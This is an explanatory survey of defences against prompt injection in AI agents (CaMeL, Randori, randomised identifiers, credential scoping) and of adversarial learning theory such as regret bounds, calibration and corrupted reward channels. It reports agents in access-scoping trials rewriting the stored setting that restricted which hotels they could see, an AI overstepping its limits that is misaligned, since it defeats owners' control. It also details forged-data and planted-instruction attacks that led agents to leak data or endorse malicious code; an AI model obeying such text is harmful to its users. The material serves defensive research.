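### Paying an invoice under CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, combines these labels with a plan that the agent fixes before it reads anything untrusted. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL using the example of sending an email. It would work as follows for the invoice.

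1. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice that the supplier emailed today.
2. A *privileged* model, which sees this request but not the email, writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and sends the money.
3. A *quarantined* model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the amount and the account number.
4. The software running the program records that both values came from the email and are therefore untrusted.
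5. Before it sends the money, the software checks a policy. Suppose the policy allows payments only to accounts on the user's list of payees. If the account isn't on the list, the software asks the user.

The result depends on what the attacker puts in the email.

| The email contains | Result |
|---|---|
| An order to forward the user's other emails | Nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards emails |
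| A criminal's account number instead of the supplier's | The number isn't on the list, so the software asks the user |
| The supplier's account number and an inflated amount | The money goes out unless the policy also limits amounts |
| An invoice from a listed supplier for paper that never arrived | The money goes out |

The second row shows what CaMeL adds to Willison's original proposal, which had two models but no labels. In that proposal, an attacker could trick the quarantined model into returning the criminal's account number, and nothing would stop the payment. CaMeL still relies on a user who can recognise a wrong account number, and Willison warns that people who have to approve many actions may start approving everything.

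### How many tasks does it cost?

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

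Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks without any attacks. It completed 37.5 percent of them with its policies on, and 67 or 71 percent with them off, depending on the model. They also cite a test in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 chat tasks. The samples are small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 37.5 percent figure is about 11 to 64 percent. The benchmark also has no real user who can approve a harmless payment, so these figures probably overstate the drop for someone willing to answer questions.

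Figures for tasks completed under attack have a different flaw, because they can include tasks that the attack has made impossible for any agent. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the planted text overwrites the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so failing the task is not evidence about the defence.

Fixing the plan in advance blocks many attacks even without labels. Garby and colleagues judged that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack needed an action that the plan for the task would never contain. But a plan can be too general to restrict anything. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose what the agent did, and two attacks succeeded this way while the policies were off.

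### What CaMeL doesn't stop

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly say that it does not aim to stop attacks that only produce misleading text. If a false document leads an agent to write a false summary, CaMeL has no action to block.

The developers also exclude a case that Garby and colleagues discuss, in which a user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and an attacker has replaced the file. The genuine and forged files come from the same place and call for the same kind of action, so a rule about origins can only block both or allow both.

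Garby and colleagues encountered this case with their own agent, Randori. Before reading any untrusted data, Randori's planning model can endorse particular values the task will need, such as an account number in a file. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks without giving up its checks. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both involving the replaced payment file. Endorsement made those two attacks possible, but removing it lowered the share of tasks completed with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, from 75 to 62.5 percent.

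Randori runs on software with a machine-checked proof of *noninterference*. Roughly, this means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probability of any trusted output, though it may affect whether the program finishes. Endorsement is a deliberate exception to this integrity guarantee, but it leaves the guarantee for secrets intact, so an attacker who gets a false account number endorsed can't use the exception to extract a secret.

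CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found that its labels don't track some kinds of influence. In a simplified version of their example, a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never touches the mark, so the mark keeps its "public" label even though it reveals something about the secret balance.

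Labels can also disappear when one agent passes information to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send a coworker a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. A second agent copied the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the third. The third treated the whole request as if its user had written it, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

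Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the data kept its label. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents and never with the new method. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, although the drop was smaller for the strongest models.

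### Forged data that looks trustworthy

An attacker can also try to make a model mistake untrusted data for trusted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes an email whose body contains text formatted like a second email from someone else. The mail program stores all of this text as part of the first email, but a language model has to infer where each email begins and ends, and may treat the second one as real.

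Let I be the agent's instructions, T the trusted data (such as the sender's address as the mail program recorded it), and U the untrusted data (such as the body of the email). The attacker adds text a to U.

- If the attacker injects an order, the model behaves as if it had received (I + a, T, U).
- If the attacker injects data, the model behaves as if it had received (I, T + a, U).

In the second case, the agent still does what its user asked, but uses forged facts. A coding agent might receive a proposed code change whose description contains a fake record that the agent has already inspected the code. The researchers used this method to get three real coding agents to propose accepting malicious changes. The agents asked their users to confirm, but their explanations also relied on the fake record.

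The forged layout doesn't have to be exact. Ordinary software would reject punctuation that doesn't match the expected format, but six language models accepted such forgeries in JSON, a common data format, between 31 and 43 percent of the time. Removing all suspicious punctuation stopped most of these attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file names that the models needed, and their accuracy on ordinary questions about the data fell from at least 81 percent to about 70.

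The researchers then tried 108 forged-data attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, with various defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted orders | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
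| Randomised identifiers | Adds unpredictable codes to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Fixes the plan and quarantines untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use, and how | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | Also treats anything that depends on untrusted data as untrusted | 0% |

Even without an added defence, the agent obeyed planted orders only 0.2 percent of the time, so a test that used only orders would have made it look safe. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged about a third of the planted orders and none of the forged data. AlignmentCheck did little better because the agent's actions fit its user's request.

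Strict tracking was the only defence that stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5 to 36.5 percent. CaMeL's normal tracking let 23.1 percent of attacks through. The researchers blame a bug that dropped the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value.

Randomised identifiers disrupted the agent's work much less, and it still completed 83.3 percent of ordinary tasks. If the sender's field has a name like "sender_f7x9k2", with a new code each time, an attacker can't produce a matching field in advance. This worked when the agent needed one particular field, but failed when the agent used a whole list, for instance to add up a customer's transactions, because it counted the forged entry along with the rest. The codes also can't protect plain text that has no named fields.

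Filters and detectors that seemed to stop nearly every attack in fixed tests have mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested systems such as CaMeL and Progent on fixed attacks too. They wrote an attack aimed at Progent and tried it on a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the new attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Progent can withstand adaptive attacks, because the reassuring wording meant to get past Progent may also have made the agent less likely to obey the attacker.

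### Assuming that the agent is compromised

Baig and colleagues assume the opposite, that an attacker already controls everything the agent does, and they limit what the agent can reach. Suppose a manager of several hotels asks an agent to read a supplier's document, and an attacker takes control of the agent through text in the document. In the usual design, the agent names a hotel in each request, and the software checks whether the manager may see that hotel's data. The manager may see the data for all of these hotels, so every request passes the check.

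The design removes the hotel's name from the request, so the agent can ask for today's reservations but can't specify another hotel. A signed credential determines which hotels the request covers, and software outside the agent restricts every database query to those hotels. The protection doesn't depend on whether the model notices the deception.

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. When the tool let the agent name a hotel and the prompt gave a plausible reason to look beyond the current one, the agent tried to do so in 26 of 41 trials, and the software supplied the data every time. Removing the option to name a hotel left the agent no way to make such a request through the tools. But in 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around the restriction by rewriting the stored setting that defined which hotels it could see, so the restriction has to be stored where the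 agent can't change it.

The credential also has to be narrow, because the formal guarantee is only that the agent sees nothing beyond what the credential allows. If the manager's credential covers 30 hotels, a compromised agent may still read the data of all 30, so the firm would need to issue a separate credential for each task.

The restrictions also slowed the system down. Opening a new database connection for every request, so that no user could inherit another's permissions, added about 640 milliseconds, 21 times as long as a typical query takes. Baig and colleagues measured this over a slow network route and expect a shorter delay elsewhere. The system they measured also used the weaker of their two enforcement methods, which lets any program that bypasses the shared software read every hotel's data.

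Limiting an agent's reach contains the damage from false evidence but doesn't stop the agent from believing it. An agent confined to one hotel can still accept a forged cancellation and give a guest's room away, but it can't do the same at other hotels. That may be all the protection the owner of the other hotels needs.

### When the task is to find out what is true

Noninterference would be the wrong goal for an agent that checks facts, because nothing it read on the web could then affect its answer.

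Developers can instead let untrusted pages influence the answer, label the answer as untrusted, and prevent it from triggering any action. An attacker then can't use the answer to take money from the user's bank account, but can still use it to mislead the user, who has to decide whether to trust it.

Other designs accept a similar loss of usefulness. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs restrict agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This suits an agent with a narrow job, such as paying known suppliers, but works much less well for a research assistant, because its user can't list in advance which sources should be able to change its conclusions.

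How much influence to allow also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and adds any requested meeting to the calendar. The email has to influence that action or the agent is useless, and the user can easily delete a false entry. A payment is harder to reverse. An agent that refuses every new account number will never pay a criminal who poses as the paper supplier and claims to have changed banks, but it will also stop paying the real supplier if it does change banks. An agent that accepts some changes needs evidence from outside the email, such as a call to a phone number it already had. Labels can distinguish the email from the call, but the agent or its user still has to judge whether the call is enough evidence.

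## Can an AI have guarantees when an adversary picks every observation?

Labels, signatures and votes all depend on some judgement about which sources an attacker controls. One branch of learning theory offers guarantees that don't require that judgement. They hold for any sequence of observations, including one an attacker chose to do the most damage, but they cover less than they first appear to.

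### Keeping up with the best forecaster

Suppose a firm's AI has to predict every morning whether the day's delivery will arrive on time. It can consult N forecasters, some of whom may work for an attacker. Every evening, the courier's tracking system reports what happened. The *multiplicative-weights algorithm* works like this:

1. The AI gives every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. Each morning, it picks a forecaster at random, with probability proportional to weight, and repeats that forecaster's prediction.
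3. Each evening, it gives every forecaster a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction or 0 for a right one.
4. It multiplies each forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small fixed number, and uses the new weights the next morning.

The AI's *regret* is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best single forecaster over the same days. If the AI sets η to √(8 × ln N / T) for a period of T days, its expected regret is at most

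√((T/2) × ln N)

whatever the forecasters predict and whatever the tracking system reports. With 10,000 days and 100 forecasters, η is about 0.061, so each error costs a forecaster about 6 percent of its weight. The bound is √(5,000 × 4.605) ≈ 152 extra errors, or 1.5 percent of days. If the best forecaster is wrong on 20 percent of days, the AI can expect to be wrong on at most about 21.5 percent.

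The proof compares two limits on the total weight. If the best forecaster makes L* errors, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL*), so the total can't be lower than that. But the total also shrinks whenever the AI is likely to be wrong, because the AI is likely to be wrong only when forecasters with a lot of weight are wrong. If the AI's expected number of errors is L, the total can't end above N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

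L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With the chosen η, each term on the right is about 76.

The bound depends on the number of forecasters only through its logarithm. An attacker who added 999,900 fake forecasters to the original 100 would raise the bound from 152 errors to 263. The fakes would easily win a vote among the same million sources, but the algorithm can tolerate them because it scores each source against outcomes.

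Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that an adversary can force this much regret on the classic algorithm. Changing η over time doesn't help much, since an adversary can still force at least two-thirds of that regret.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, deliveries should be on time on about 30 percent of the days when it forecasts a 30 percent chance of on-time delivery. No fixed rule can guarantee calibration, because an attacker who knows the rule can make the delivery late whenever the forecast is 50 percent or more and on time whenever it is lower. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

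Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated whatever the outcomes are. An attacker may know the method and all past forecasts, but must choose each outcome before seeing that day's forecast. This condition fails if, for example, a supplier can read the AI's delivery forecast before deciding when to send the van.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes a later proof by Hart. If the forecaster knew the probability with which the attacker was about to choose each outcome, it could announce that probability, rounded to one of k values, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well without this knowledge. Over T days, rounding adds an error of roughly T/k and chance adds roughly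 √(kT). The two errors are equal when k is about T^(1/3), which gives a total of about T^(2/3).

The total error is the sum, over every probability the forecaster used, of the gap between the expected and actual number of on-time deliveries. For T = 10,000 days, T^(2/3) is about 464, or 4.6 percent of days, ignoring constant factors. Dai and Fishelson reduced the exponent from 0.6667 to 0.6629, the first explicit figure below two-thirds, which lowers 464 only to about 449. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that an adversary can force the error to grow at least as fast as T^0.54, which limits further improvement.

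A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain before each rainy day and 0 percent before each dry one. Another always says 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first would help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Since a forecaster can be calibrated whatever the weather, a good calibration record is weak evidence that it understands the weather.

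### A perfect record on a forged feed

Suppose the attacker controls the tracking system and reports every delivery as on time, although the vans stopped coming months ago. A forecaster who always says "on time" never makes a recorded error. The AI soon follows this forecaster almost exclusively and has low regret and good calibration, even though the warehouse is empty. The guarantees still hold because they concern only the reports the AI received, which are the same whether or not the vans came.

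An attacker who controls one forecaster as well as the feed can use the algorithm to build that forecaster's reputation. If its predictions always match the reports while the other 99 forecasters are right half the time, then with the η above it holds about 81 percent of the total weight after 200 days and more than 99.9 percent after 400. The attacker can then make it give one false prediction on the day that matters most to the firm. The forecaster loses only 6 percent of its weight, because the algorithm counts every error the same. Scoring errors by the harm they cause would help, but only if the AI knew which days were important and how much harm an error could do.

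### When the adversary reacts

The delivery forecasts didn't affect the courier's behaviour. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret becomes much harder to interpret when an adversary adapts to the learner's choices.

Suppose a buying agent chooses each day between suppliers A and B, which secretly have the same owner. If the agent's first order goes to A, both suppliers charge the maximum price from then on, and if it goes to B, both charge the minimum. An agent that starts with A has no regret afterwards, because B charges the same as A on each later day. Yet an agent that had bought only from B would have paid the minimum all along.

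The ordinary definition compares the agent with someone who could secretly switch to B on a given day while the owner reacted as if nothing had changed. Let f_t be the loss on day t, which may depend on every choice up to then. If the agent's choices are x₁, x₂ and so on, and y is the alternative, ordinary regret compares

f_t(x₁, …, x_(t−1), x_t) with f_t(x₁, …, x_(t−1), y)

Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret*, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by choosing y from the beginning:

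f_t(x₁, …, x_(t−1), x_t) with f_t(y, …, y)

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary. The owner in the example only needs to know which supplier the agent is more likely to try first, and punish the agent forever if it makes that choice. With two suppliers, the agent makes the punished choice with a probability of at least one half, so its expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of days, even though its ordinary regret is zero. They also note that an algorithm could achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the adversary into making every alternative worse.

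A guarantee is possible if the adversary has a short memory. The agent keeps each choice for a block of several days, long enough for the adversary to forget what came before. It then learns from the average loss in each block. Suppose prices depend only on today's and yesterday's choices, and the agent sees only the price it pays. With a standard algorithm and ten-day blocks, the paper's formula limits policy regret to about 2,000 units over 10,000 days, where one unit is the largest possible loss in a day. The same algorithm's ordinary regret is at most about 310 units. Assuming a short memory is reasonable when modeling the cost of switching suppliers, but not when facing an attacker who keeps records.

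### Mistakes that no average repairs

The firm can tolerate 152 extra errors if each causes a late delivery, but not if one lets an intruder destroy all its records. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and assume they can recover from the bad ones.

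Plaut and colleagues instead treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the probability of avoiding it in every round. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each of 10,000 rounds has a high average payoff, but only a 0.0045 percent chance (0.999^10,000) of avoiding catastrophe throughout. For a 90 percent chance, the risk in each round would have to be about one in 95,000.

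In one setting, the agent can ask a mentor what to do. In general, an algorithm must either keep asking forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, because it can't safely find out which actions are fatal by trying them. But if the mentor follows some rule from a family that an algorithm could learn if mistakes weren't fatal, both the regret and the rate of questions can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has asked about and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

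The guarantee assumes the mentor's answers are genuine. An attacker who can forge them gains control when the agent is least sure what to do. An attacker who controls the agent's sensors could also make a dangerous situation look familiar, so the agent never asks the mentor.

### Corrupted rewards and the value of one honest channel

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a reward signal that indicates how well it is doing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when that signal is wrong. In one of its examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell which of the two rewards is faulty.

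Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can be guaranteed to do well without some assumption about how the signal can go wrong. Their proof applies the earlier argument about two worlds that look the same. Every possible world has a mirror world in which an action truly worth r is worth 1 − r, and the corruption differs so that the readings are the same. A robot that earns 0.9 per step in one world earns 0.1 in the other, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

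Knowing that the signal may be corrupt doesn't solve the problem, even if the corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true reward from the readings. They constructed cases with at most two corrupt situations in which this agent explores every situation and then stays permanently in a nearly worthless one. With ten situations that might be corrupt, its worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

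The agent can't correct itself because it learns the value of a situation only while in it. If the sensor in the shower is faulty, the robot has no other evidence about the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied agents that can also get feedback about a situation from outside it. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

Suppose a robot measures the value of two rooms, at most one of which corrupts its readings, and gets 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. If it can measure each room only from inside, room 1 might really be worth 1, or room 2 might really be worth 0. If it can measure both rooms from either one and gets the same values in both places, those values must be right, because at least one room gives accurate readings.

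The general theorem gives two conditions, either of which lets the agent learn the true rewards in a finite expected time. The first applies when at most q situations corrupt what the agent observes, and requires that the agent can assess each situation from more than 2q others and take the majority answer. The second requires that the agent can assess each situation from one it knows to be safe. With 50 corrupt situations, the agent would therefore need to assess each situation from 101 others under the first condition, but from only one under the second. In both cases, its average regret then falls to zero, provided it can always get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is fatal.

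This is why a single channel outside the attacker's control is so valuable. It doesn't have to carry much information, because it only has to distinguish the real world from the mirror world. It can also make occasional errors, as long as they are independent, because repeated answers can outweigh them. But if an attacker might control the channel, the limit on trust derived earlier still applies, however many answers agree.

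The channel also has to provide evidence about the question at issue. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that learns what a person wants by watching them, but misreads the person's actions in one situation. Its observations in other situations are accurate, but they give no evidence about whether the person likes that one.

They expected agents that learn values from stories to meet the majority condition, because stories can describe almost any situation and an agent can hear them in many places. This protects an agent well against a sensor that fails in a few places, but much less well against an author who has written most of the stories.

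An agent without outside feedback can still reduce the damage by choosing at random among situations with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. Everitt and colleagues call this *quantilisation*. When high rewards are common and the agent can stay in any situation it chooses, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step if no more than 0.1 percent of situations are corrupt. At 10 percent, the bound rises to about 0.53, so an attacker who can easily create corrupt situations with high observed reward can undo most of the benefit.

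### Choosing the best worst case

An agent can also prepare for several possible worlds without deciding how likely each one is. In *infra-Bayesianism*, the approach that Kosoy's physicalist agent uses, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent evaluates each action under the distribution in the set that is worst for that action, then takes the action with the best worst-case result.

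Diffractor motivates infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by arguing that an agent can't expect its hypotheses to include a perfect description of the world, because the world contains the agent and may contain things more complicated than the agent. But the agent may still be able to learn some true property, such as that every other digit in a sequence is 0, and rely on that without assuming anything about the rest. Diffractor calls whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". If nobody is working against the agent, it does at least as well as the worst-case guarantee.

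*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two actions. Action A succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and action B with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary may change both probabilities within those limits in every round. The worst case is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the agent always chooses B.

| True probabilities | A succeeds | B succeeds | Effect of choosing B |
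|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for both | 0.3 | 0.4 | Gains 0.1 per round |
| Worst for A, best for B | 0.3 | 0.8 | Gains 0.5 per round |
| Best for A, worst for B | 0.7 | 0.4 | Loses 0.3 per round |

The agent is guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and an adversary can't lure it to A by making A look good for a while. But if nobody is interfering and the last row is true, the agent misses out on 3,000 successes over 10,000 rounds, and no amount of evidence for A will make it switch. The comparison with Bayesian agents in this example is less impressive than the paper's title suggests, because the Bayesian agents that did worse started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly would also choose B.

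A second experiment lets the agent learn which of two actions succeeds 70 percent of the time and which succeeds 30 percent. In risky worlds, the better action also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which action is better, but none to whether the world is risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
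|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better in risky worlds only when the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the danger. An attacker who controls the evidence may be able to cause that mistake. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. A regret of 39.6 in a safe world is equivalent to taking the worse action 99 times. These were small simulations, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to tasks in which one decision affects the next.

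The agent's caution depends on what the set contains. A hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict only what follows from one recommended action in each situation and make no predictions about other actions. A hypothesis's worst case guarantees nothing about the real world if the hypothesis leaves that world out, but a hypothesis that includes everything an attacker might do may leave the agent with no useful choice.

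The second position includes the robot that can't tell whether the shower reward or the cake reward is false. Suppose the true reward is worth 1 and the false one is worth 0. Either action could then earn 0, so the robot does best by tossing a coin, which earns 0.5 on average if the attacker can't predict the toss. If the robot can ask someone the attacker doesn't control, it can rule out one of the two worlds and guarantee itself 1.
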